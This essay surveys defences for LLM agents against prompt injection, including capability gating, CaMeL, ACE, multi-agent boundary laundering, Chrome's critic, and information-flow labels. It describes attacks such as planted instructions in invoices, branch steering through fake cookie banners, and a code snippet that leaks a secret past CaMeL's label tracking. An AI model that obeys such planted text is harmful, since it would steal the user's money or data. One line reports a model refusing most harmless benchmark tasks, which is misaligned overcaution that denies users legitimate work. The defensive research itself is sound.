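An agent can't choose a tool it doesn't have. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarize an email from a stranger. If the agent can also send, forward and delete mail while it reads the message, safety depends entirely on the model refusing the stranger's instructions. The paper's method, *risk-aware causal gating*, recomputes at every step which tools the agent is offered. For this to work, the harness must also refuse calls to any other tools.

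Each tool has a description of the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk, and any authorization it requires. The method searches for the chain of tools from the current state to the goal with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk. A low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk one 1 and a high-risk one 4. The method then shows the agent only the tools that could come next in that chain, and hides a risky tool until its authorization is in place. If the task is to reply to Dana's email, the sending tool appears only once a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can supply an authorization, the method stops with a request for outside help.

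Iyer and Babu tested this with 182 tasks and 100 simulated email, calendar and file tools. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before the agent was authorized to use it. For each of these 80, they worded a planted instruction three ways, for a total of 240 attacks. The agent was a simple program that obeyed the attacker whenever the target tool was visible, so any real model should resist at least as well.

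| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run now | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next ones on the shortest path | 0.20 | 25% |
| Causal gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

All five methods completed every task when there was no attack. The last two rows show almost the same number of risky tools, so the benefit comes more from when a tool appears than from how many there are. Setting λ to 0.5 caused half the tasks that needed authorization to fail, because the search kept choosing short paths through dangerous tools that the gate then withheld.

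Seven commercial models gave the same results for the last two methods, 25% and 0%. These scores probably reflect the tool menus rather than the models' judgment, because the menus were very short and the harness forced the models to pick a tool where it could. The 25% is just the share of the 80 tasks that Iyer and Babu gave a dangerous shortcut. They haven't tested the method on a benchmark written by someone else.

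The guarantee depends on where authorizations come from. When the attacker's text could forge one, causal gating fell back to 25%. In the benchmark, the step that reads an email can also supply the approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu assume that such approvals come from verified metadata or the user, but a developer could easily let the email's text supply them by mistake.

Hiding tools also doesn't prevent bad arguments to a tool the task needs. It would stop the invoice assistant from forwarding payslips to a stranger, but the payment tool has to be available at some point, and the thief only needs to change the account number.

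### The invoice, module by module

Suppose the user names the supplier in the request and has paid it before, so its account is on a saved list. The procedure then gives an allocation like this one:

| Module | What it reads | What it may do | What it can still bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (model) | The user's request; a yes or no from the payee check | Request a search, a reading and one payment | Payment at the wrong time, or none |
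| Mail tool (code) | The mailbox, including untrusted mail | Return one PDF sent from the supplier's known address | The wrong PDF reaches the reader |
| Text extractor (code in the sandbox) | That PDF, which is untrusted | Return its text, without network access | The reader sees altered text |
| Email reader (model) | The extracted text, which is untrusted | Return an account number and an amount | The payment fails |
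| Payee check (code) | The reader's two values; the saved account; the £340 in the request | Answer yes or no | A bad invoice passes, but the money still goes to the supplier |
| Payment tool (code) | The bank credential; the saved account | Pay £340 once to that account, after a yes | Nothing further |

The mail tool handles untrusted content and private data but can't send anything out. The payment tool can move money but never receives the email. Only two values and a yes or no pass between them.

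Suppose the bank lets the assistant send up to £10,000 a day and the mailbox holds 6,000 messages. In an undivided agent, an attacker who takes over the email reader could steal up to £10,000 and read all 6,000 messages.

Moving the reader into its own module with no access to the bank protects the mailbox, since the reader sees only one PDF. But if the payment tool accepts whatever account and amount the reader returns, the worst financial loss is still £10,000. Taking the amount from the user's request and allowing only one payment reduces this to £340. With the full allocation in the table, the attacker gets nothing, and the worst outcome is an unpaid invoice.

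These figures apply only to the reader. Unless the bank enforces a lower limit, an attacker who takes over the payment tool can still send £10,000, because that tool holds the bank credential. The allocation also makes the assistant less useful, because it refuses to pay a new supplier, or one that really has changed banks, until the user confirms the account some other way, such as by calling a number they already had. A user who skips the call and approves the thief's account still loses the £340.

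## Keeping the planner away from untrusted content

In the allocation above, the planner reads the user's request but none of the mail, even though the mail contains the invoice. It can still write a plan that refers to values it hasn't seen, much as a programmer writes `total = price * quantity` without knowing the price. Another module reads the mail and supplies the values, and ordinary code carries out the plan.

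### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the *dual-model pattern*, which he proposed in April 2023. One model, the planner, takes the user's request and can call tools. A second model, the *quarantined reader*, reads any text a stranger may have written and has no tools. The harness stores each of the reader's answers under a name such as `$email-summary-1` and gives the planner only the name. The planner can have the harness show the user the text stored under that name. The stranger's words never enter the planner's context, so the stranger can't use them to give the planner instructions.

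*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, has a typical reader. Each call gives the reader the inputs and an objective that the planner wrote. The reader has no tools and no memory of the plan, and the model's API forces its reply into a fixed format, or *schema*. If the inputs don't contain the answer, the reader should return an explicit failure value where the schema has one. For the invoice, the schema might allow an amount, "not found" and an eight-digit account number, which is too short to hold a paragraph of instructions.

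Looser schemas leave attackers more room to inject instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, suggests that a coding agent should see untrusted documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), discussing the paper under the same title, wonders whether 30 characters is safe, since an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, after a command that deletes files.

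Even a tight schema can't guarantee that the value is right. The Google DeepMind researchers behind CaMeL, the next design below, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document. Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly writes steps to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But text planted in the notes can cause the reader to return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there. The dual-model pattern protects the *control flow* (which tools run, in what order and under what conditions) but not the *data flow* (the values those tools receive).

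### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") keeps the planner and the reader and adds an *interpreter*, a piece of ordinary code that runs the plan and makes all the tool calls. The planner writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which the researchers chose because language models are already good at writing Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

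```
supplier = saved_payee("Hartley Print")
mail     = find_mail(sender=supplier.email, subject="invoice")
text     = extract_text(mail.pdf)
invoice  = ask_reader("Find the account number and amount due",
                      text, schema=Invoice)
if invoice.account == supplier.account and invoice.amount == 340:
    pay(supplier.account, 340)
    tell_user("Paid.")
else:
    tell_user("The invoice does not match the saved details.")
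```

The planner writes all of this before any tool runs, using only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. The interpreter then runs it line by line. It looks up the saved supplier, finds the supplier's email, and has the sandbox extract the text of the PDF. It passes the text to the reader along with the planner's question, and stores the two values the reader returns. If they match the saved account and the £340 in the request, the interpreter makes the payment. In the allocation above, the planner received a yes or no from the payee check, but here the interpreter acts on the result and the planner receives nothing from the mail.

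Suppose the thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox and sends a PDF from the right address. If text in the PDF causes the reader to return the thief's account number, the comparison fails and the user gets a warning. If the PDF contains an instruction to forward last month's payslips, they aren't forwarded, because the reader has no mail tool and the program contains no line that forwards mail.

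The fixed program also prevents a type of theft that a list of approved payees would miss. In AgentDojo's banking suite, one attack hides text in a bill that tells the agent to also pay the attacker a fixed sum. A payee list stops this because the attacker isn't on it, but *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) points out that the list doesn't stop an injection that pays a listed biller a second time. The program above contains one payment, outside any loop, so no email can make it pay twice.

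If the supplier were new, the planner might reasonably write `pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)`, which is less safe because the thief could choose both values without changing any of the program's steps. CaMeL addresses this by tracking which sources each value came from and checking a policy before each tool call. The account number came from an email, so a policy of paying only trusted accounts would either block the call or ask the user. CaMeL calls the tags that record these sources "capabilities", but they are labels on data, not the unforgeable references that Hardy and Miller meant by the term.

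Because the whole plan exists before it runs, software can check it first. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of every point the program can reach and every step between them. A model checker then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. One rule is that no call that sends money may use a recipient or an amount from a tainted source. The invoice program passes, since both values come from the user's side. The version that pays `invoice.account` would fail before the agent opened the mailbox, and the planner would get back the path that broke the rule so it could write a better program. The method sometimes rejects a safe plan, because it has to assume that a loop may run any number of times.

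Willison also likes that CaMeL can keep the user's mail private from the company that runs the planner. Extracting values is easier than planning, so the reader can be a small model on the user's own computer. And he likes that CaMeL doesn't depend on a second AI model to catch every attack.

The CaMeL paper does not describe prompt injection as solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users can still tire of approval requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

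### When the tool descriptions are hostile

The planner also reads tool descriptions, and in a system with third-party apps, outsiders write them. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026) examined what a malicious app could do to an earlier design called IsolateGPT.

IsolateGPT runs each app in its own sandbox, connected to a central hub. A planning model in the hub reads the request and the app descriptions and drafts a detailed plan. The hub then keeps only the plan's list of apps that may take part. A second model picks an app from the list, reads its output, picks the next one, and so on until it judges that the job is done.

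Li and colleagues found three weaknesses in the public implementation, none of which requires an app to escape its sandbox. An app's output could interrupt the run and make the user's request fail. The output could also hijack the model that chose the next step, since that model read everything the apps returned. An app's description could manipulate the planning model, which an attacker might use to get a malicious app included or a legitimate one left out. IsolateGPT had isolated the apps from each other but left each app a path to the controlling module. Discarding the detailed plan made this worse, because later choices could not be checked against it.

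ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) makes the plan in two stages. The first planner receives only the user's request and writes an *abstract* plan using hypothetical tools. For a request to email a file to John, the plan might use a "file reader" and an "email sender", whether or not apps with those names exist. A second planner then matches each abstract tool with an installed app. Before anything runs, ordinary code checks the resulting *concrete* plan against the user's rules about which apps may receive which information. The system then executes the plan with the apps isolated from each other.

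Some module still has to read the descriptions to match apps to steps, so a misleading description might get its app assigned a step it shouldn't have. But it can't add a step to the plan, so an app described as the best choice for every payment has no effect on a plan to summarize a document.

ACE stopped all the attacks in two standard benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and the new attacks against IsolateGPT. It completed over 80% of the tasks in a tool-use suite from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Those tasks suit the design because a planner can usually identify the necessary tools from the request.

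### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A planner can handle some tasks that depend on data it hasn't seen. Suppose the user asks it to send all of this month's invoices to accounting. The planner doesn't know how many there are or which files contain them, but it can write a loop that sends each file to a separate reader, gets back a yes or no, and forwards the files marked yes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the *map-reduce* pattern. A hostile file can change its own answer, and so be wrongly forwarded or left out, but it can't affect the answer for any other file.

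A planner can also write branches for events that may not happen, as the invoice program does with its `else`, but the program can't handle events the planner left out. If the PDF needs a password that the supplier sent in a second email, an ordinary agent would read the first message and look for the second. The invoice program has no branch for this, so it fails.

Some requests make advance planning impossible. If the user writes "do whatever Anna asks in her email", the steps are in the email, which the planner can't read. The safest response is probably to show the user what Anna asks for. If the user then repeats it as a request, the planner can work from that.

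*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measures how much planning in advance reduces performance on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a lead agent delegates industrial maintenance questions to four specialized agents. On 112 tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

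Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, it became clear that another step was needed only after a tool had returned its result. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby machine or period instead. The planner's program continued with that data because the planner hadn't written a check for this. These mistakes involve no attacker, and a planner that could read the result might well have caught them. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to document the exact format of every tool's output in advance, since a planner can't write code to parse a result whose structure it doesn't know.

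Another design, Fides, calls the planner again after every step but hides the contents of the tool results from it. This lets the planner write one action at a time instead of a complete program. Fides doesn't solve the problem of Anna's email, because the planner still can't read the instructions.

Given these limits, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They recommend deliberately building agents that can't do arbitrary tasks. The invoice assistant can work within this restriction because paying a known supplier involves the same few steps every month.

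### Planning without seeing the screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gets CaMeL to work for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Planning in advance seems hardest for these agents. They normally look at the screen before every action, since the same click can log in or delete a file depending on what is under the pointer. The paper argues that screens vary endlessly but are predictable enough for a planner to list the likely situations. For example, a web page may show a cookie banner, or the browser may already be open.

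In their method, called NOVA, the planner writes a program that repeats three steps. First, a vision model, acting as the quarantined reader, describes the current screen. Second, another quarantined model compares the description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and returns true or false. Third, the interpreter uses this answer to choose a branch, then clicks or types. The planner never sees the screen, the description or the answer.

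The resulting programs are long. On AgentDojo, where tools have names like `send_email`, CaMeL's plans averaged 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches. With NOVA on computer tasks, they averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They first ran three models without isolation, with a limit of 15 steps, and then tried CaMeL with NOVA on the tasks each model had completed:

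| Model that reads the screen | Tasks completed without isolation | Completed with isolation, one attempt | Completed with isolation, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The paper's headline result is that isolation retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure takes the best of five attempts and assumes that somebody can identify the successful one. Five attempts may be acceptable for changing a font, but not for paying a bill. With one attempt, the system completed only 28% of the tasks that Claude completed without isolation.

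The paper also reports a 19% improvement for small models, which again depends on extra attempts. With isolation, UI-TARS completed 51 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically on the first attempt, and 77 when it had three attempts. Without isolation, it completed 60.

Even so, the results are better than one might expect from a planner that never sees the screen, and better planners should improve them. The three screen-reading models differ greatly in strength, but all scored between 65% and 68% on the 60 UI-TARS tasks with five attempts, so the planner seems to matter more than the screen-reading model. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 and the next best, Grok-4, completed 10. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no good strategy for complicated applications. These models all date from 2025, and today's are considerably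 stronger.

Token use depends on how often the planner runs. CaMeL with NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as an agent without isolation. Fides did about as well with five attempts but used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the planner the full history again at every step.

Isolation guarantees that the agent performs only actions in the plan, but an attacker can still influence which of them it performs. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to find and close any cookie banner, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

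One defense compares the vision model's output with the page's underlying code, and another has a second model check that output. The first blocked some static advertisements but failed on interactive ones. The second had trouble telling fake banners from real ones without also rejecting legitimate clicks. Another attack got past both defenses by changing the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model returned plausible but false coordinates.

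CaMeL's data policies are hard to apply to an agent that works by clicking, because clicks are too low-level for rules about payments. An invoice assistant is therefore safer with a payment tool that takes an account number and an amount than with a mouse and the bank's website. If it must use the website, an attacker has to mislead the page-reading component several times in a coordinated way to redirect a transfer, which is harder than getting one click on a fake banner.

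### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Many systems have a lead agent that delegates work to other agents. Such a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an example that has a lead agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

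The database agent fetched the records and the lead agent had its reader summarize them, without either agent's planner seeing them. The lead agent's program then put the summary in a message to the notification agent, after the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The notification agent treats the lead agent as its user, so its planner read the whole message as trusted, including the planted instruction. The planner then wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

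Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure *boundary laundering*, since untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They also prove that the failure extends beyond their example. In any system of two or more agents where each reports to one parent and some tool returns untrusted data, some user request lets that data shape an agent's plan, provided the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a call to another.

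Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides every handoff into a message in ordinary language, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and a set of named values, which that planner can refer to but not see. The lead agent would now write "Send the provided content to Julie on Slack" and attach the summary as a value called `content`. The interpreter refuses to send a message whose text depends on any tool's output, so the planner that writes the handoff can't mix the two parts by mistake.

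To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialized agents under a lead agent and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. They left CaMeL's policies on data switched off, so the results measure the isolation of the planners alone:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
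| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in individual agents used boundary laundering. The drop from 0.2% to zero is small, but these attacks weren't designed to exploit that weakness, and an attacker who knew about it would presumably succeed more often. Two older models account for most of the 12.9% in the last row. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because in large-scale tests, attacks that adapt to the target have broken every frontier model tried.

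Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success on AssetOpsBench, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. The effect on the divided AgentDojo is harder to judge for Fable 5, which refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

The guarantee covers agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent and starts fresh. Untrusted text can travel by other routes when agents share a memory, talk to each other as equals or keep a history between calls. Branch steering also remains possible. The current interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, such as when a value depends on untrusted data only through a branch the program didn't take.

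### Chrome lets its planner read the page

Google chose a different design for its Chrome agent, which has to work on websites that nobody prepared for it. Parker (2025) described the design in December 2025 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, and accepts that the planner is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection because it reads web pages. The design tries to limit what a deceived planner can do.

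Before each action takes effect, a second model called the *User Alignment Critic* checks whether the action serves the user's goal. Parker names the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planner returns control to the user.

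A hostile page can't add an action in CaMeL, because the plan is already complete, but in Chrome it can get the planner to propose anything. Safety in Chrome depends on a critic model detecting that the proposal is wrong. The critic should easily reject a proposal to forward payslips when the user asked to pay an invoice. A payment of £340 to the thief's account is harder to catch, because it looks like what the user wanted and the critic lacks the context that might reveal the difference. Chrome's agent therefore also tries to pause for the user before a purchase or payment.

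In return, Chrome's planner can react to what it sees. If a shop has sold out of an item, the planner can look elsewhere even if no one wrote a branch for that case beforehand.

Chrome's other main limit concerns a web page's *origin*, which is the combination of its scheme (such as `https`), host name and port number. Under the *same-origin policy*, browsers stop scripts on a page from reading data that belongs to a different origin. An agent can get around this policy by reading a page on one site and typing what it learned into another.

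Parker's design therefore gives each task two sets of origins. The agent may read from the *read-only* set, and may read, click and type on the *read-writable* set. The browser hides from the model any frame whose origin is in neither set, such as an advertisement. The planner can propose new origins, but a separate gating function that receives no untrusted web content decides whether they are relevant to the task. For a grocery order, the recipe site might be read-only, the shop read-writable, and the user's bank in neither set. A deceived planner could then leak the recipe to the shop but couldn't read the bank balance.

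Google's first release tracked only the read-writable set, so the browser couldn't distinguish a site the agent needed to read from one where it also needed to act. Parker explained that Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them.

Independent tests soon afterwards suggested the boundary was still loose. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. When they asked Chrome's agent to summarize a page, it also read embedded frames from other origins. After an update in late January, it could also type into pages when the user asked. A hostile page would need both abilities and a successful injection to steal data from another site. Chrome's model refused the simple injection they tried, and they didn't attempt a sophisticated one. They did carry out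 the full theft on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser in agent mode.

Chrome's gating function may have judged the frames relevant to a summary of the page, so these results don't prove that Chrome's origin sets failed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome judges relevance, or how well that judgment withstands hostile input.

Data can also cross between sites with no attacker involved. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to write a summary of a page in a text box on that page. If the page contains a frame from another site, the agent may copy the frame's contents into the box. In the paper's tests of five agentic browsers, such leaks occurred both with and without attacks. A critic that checks whether an action serves the user's goal could easily approve the copying, because the user asked for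 a summary. The paper proposes labeling data with its origin and asking the user before writing it to a different origin.

Google's public description had changed little by August 2026. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) says that the critic still sees only metadata, that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant" to the task, and that the agent stops for approval before steps such as a financial transaction. The post doesn't mention separate sets of origins for reading and writing, so it is unclear whether Chrome has moved beyond the simpler version.

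## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

An agent that follows a fixed plan exactly can still pay a thief. If the supplier in the invoice example is new, whoever controls the PDF can choose the account and the amount.

To prevent this, the harness can attach a *label* to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may receive it, and check the labels before a tool takes a consequential action. Computer scientists call this *information-flow control* and have worked on it since the 1970s.

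### How labels combine

A label's *integrity* half records who could have influenced the data, and its *confidentiality* half records who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which each half has two values. Data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, and public data may go wherever secret data may go, but not the reverse. These rules are written T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, where ⊑ means "may flow to".

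Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced Fides, also allow labels that list people. Suppose the agent writes a message that combines a line from the invoice, which the user and the supplier may read, with a figure from a payslip, which the user and the employer may read. Only someone allowed to read both sources may read the message:

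{user, supplier} ∩ {user, employer} = {user}

Anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the message, so the integrity halves combine the other way:

{supplier} ∪ {employer} = {supplier, employer}

This combination is called a *join*, written ⊔. A join never makes data more trusted or more public. Nikolaou and colleagues use a ranking instead of lists. The ranks, from best to worst, are: values written in the plan, values from the user, outside tool results, and the quarantined reader's answers. A value computed from several others takes the worst rank among them.

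Labels are hard to track through a language model because nobody can tell which parts of its context influenced a reply. Fides therefore labels each reply with the join of all the labels in the context. A stranger's email would make all the planner's later tool calls untrusted if it entered the planner's context, so Fides keeps such text in variables that the planner can't see.

Costa and colleagues give two rules for checking a tool call. A consequential call, such as a payment, may proceed only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out may proceed only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. The second rule alone wouldn't prevent a planted instruction from triggering an email, but it would limit what the email could reveal.

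### The account number, label by label

In the program for a known supplier, the labels come out like this, where "the sender" is whoever wrote from the supplier's address:

| Value | Who could have influenced it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier.account` | The user, who saved it | Yes |
| `text` | The sender | No |
| `invoice.account` | The sender, and the user through the planner's question | No |
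| Whether the two accounts match | The user and the sender | No |

If the supplier is new and the planner writes `pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)`, the check blocks the call because the account number's label includes the sender. It does so even if the number is in the right format and the email is convincing. The agent can then ask the user.

In the program for a known supplier, the call `pay(supplier.account, 340)` uses two trusted values, so it passes a check that covers only the recipient and the amount. But the call is inside an `if` whose condition depends on the PDF, so the PDF's sender influences whether the payment happens. A strict tracker treats everything in that branch as untrusted and refuses a payment the user wants.

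The solution is *endorsement*, an explicit decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The developer can endorse the yes or no from the comparison. The sender can then choose only whether the supplier gets £340 or nothing. Endorsing `invoice.account` would let the sender choose who gets the money.

### Noninterference

*Noninterference* is the standard goal for labels. It requires that changing untrusted inputs does not change any result labeled trusted, and that changing secrets does not change any result labeled public.

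To write this down, let *P* be a program with a trusted input *t* and an untrusted input *u*, and let *P*ₜ(*t*, *u*) be the part of its result that is labeled trusted. Then for every *t*, *u* and *u*′:

*P*ₜ(*t*, *u*) = *P*ₜ(*t*, *u*′)

In the invoice example, *t* is the user's request and the saved account, and *u* is the email. No matter how a thief rewrites the email, an account number that the program labels trusted stays the same. The rule for secrets has the same form, with public inputs in place of trusted ones and secret inputs in place of untrusted ones.

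### Leaks through a skipped branch and through retries

Tracking can look complete and still violate noninterference. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe two such leaks in CaMeL. The first is a trick that dates from 1974. In outline, the program is:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
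if rich:
    send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

The balance is secret, so CaMeL would block an email sent directly from the first `if`. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets `tmp` to False inside a branch that depends on the balance, so CaMeL labels `tmp` secret. The program then skips `rich = False` because `tmp` is False. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so `rich` is still True and still public, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, `tmp` stays True, `rich` becomes False and no email is sent. In both cases `rich` is labeled public, even though its value reveals whether the balance is above the threshold.

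An honest planner that has never seen hostile text is unlikely to write this program, but a guarantee that holds only if the planner is honest is weaker than one that holds for any program the planner writes.

The second leak is in the retry loop. When an attempt fails, Python code outside CaMeL's tracked interpreter starts another one with clean labels. Whether a policy blocked the first attempt may depend on a secret, so the failure can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that secret. Most tracking systems allow one such answer to leak per run, but a retry loop can leak many. Fourteen answers are enough to determine a balance in whole pounds if it is below £16,384. CaMeL censors the error messages passed to the next attempt, but nobody has proved that this is enough to stop the leak.

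Garby and colleagues also found a plainer bug. When a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into a string, the result counts as trusted.

### What LLMbda proves

Their remedy is LLMbda, a very small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of execution passes labels on. The result of an `if` takes on the label of its condition, whichever branch runs. A program can't reassign variables, but it can add to its conversation with the model, so the conversation has a label too. The interpreter blocks additions to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret. A program can also start a separate conversation for untrusted text, so a developer can build a quarantined reader in the language and the harness doesn't have to impose one.

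Garby and colleagues close the second leak by putting the retry loop inside the tracked language, but then any untrusted data in a failed attempt taints the next plan. Their agent, Randori, therefore first tries its program on an invented bank account, where payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. When the program works, the model writes a final version, which runs once on the real account. The retries reveal nothing because they never involve real data. The drawback is that Randori can't recover from an error in the live run, and the practice runs don't show which steps the label checks will block.

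Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for every program in LLMbda, including programs that a model writes and runs during execution, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The proof covers the same interpreter that calls the model, so there is no separate, unproved implementation.

A model's replies vary from run to run, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let *μ* and *ν* be the probabilities of each visible result for two versions of the email. If the program always finishes, *μ* and *ν* must be equal. If it sometimes stops without a result, for example because a check blocked it, they can differ, but only by a limited amount:

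distance(*μ*, *ν*) ≤ (chance of stopping under *μ* + chance of stopping under *ν*) ÷ 2

If one version of the email makes the program stop 4% of the time and the other never does, the two distributions are at most 2 percentage points apart.

A second theorem covers endorsement. However the program endorses untrusted data, and whatever that data contains, secrets still can't affect public results.

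The theorems assume that someone has labeled the data sources correctly and put the right checks in the tools. Randori's payment tool, for example, requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount, so a hostile invoice could still change a £340 payment to £3,400 as long as the money went to the right supplier. The theorems don't rule this out, because the tool is enforcing the policy its developers wrote. The model also represents the bank as a set of functions inside the language, so the proof doesn't cover a real bank's software.

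### What the banking test shows

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the 16 tasks and 144 task-attack pairs of AgentDojo's banking suite. They ran each task and each pair three times and also reran CaMeL with its data policies off and on. The table shows how many of the 48 runs without an attack succeeded, with 95% confidence intervals:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 36 (56–94%) | 31 (43–87%) |
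| CaMeL, policies off | 32 (43–90%) | 34 (49–92%) |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 (11–64%) | 18 (11–64%) |

The policies reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half, while Randori with its checks on did about as well as CaMeL without any. But the comparison favors Randori, which implements only some of CaMeL's policies, in a looser form, and lets the planner endorse data. There are also only 16 different tasks, so the intervals are wide, and even those for 36 and 18 out of 48 overlap.

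Attacks succeeded in 2 of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs across three models, mostly because the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything, rather than because of the labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs an action that would never be in the plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan is generally enough to stop it. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment for the attacker to redirect. Only the other 47 pairs test the checks on data, because their plans contain something the attacker could use. Both successful attacks were in these pairs on GPT-5.2, where Randori resisted 139 of 141 runs, with an interval of 90% to 99.8%.

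With its policies off, CaMeL let through two of the 97 attacks. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any available tool, so the file's contents determined what happened next, and writing the plan in advance offered little protection.

When CaMeL was tested on AgentDojo's stock attacks, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with policies on. Against these attacks, the policies seem to give up a lot of useful work for very little security. Current models mostly resist the same attacks unaided, so a harder test is needed to show what the labels add.

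### The same cost in TypeGuard, and a harder test

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents TypeGuard, a system in which the agent writes programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what outside effects it can have. A type checker rejects any program with a forbidden effect before it runs, and LIO, an established library, tracks labels during execution.

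Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard completed 15 of the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack suite without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies. Zhou and colleagues have since renamed the system ELBA and tested it with four newer models. Across the four models, ELBA completed 64 of 84 tasks without policies and 37 with them, while CaMeL completed 61 without policies and 20 with them.

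ELBA's policy implements the rule David C relayed, that a model which reads someone's data drops to that party's privileges. A subagent that has read a stranger's message can still make tool calls that the labels allow, whereas CaMeL's quarantined reader has no tools. ELBA can also choose its next step after seeing some data. This flexibility probably explains its lead over CaMeL, but ELBA takes about three times as long to run.

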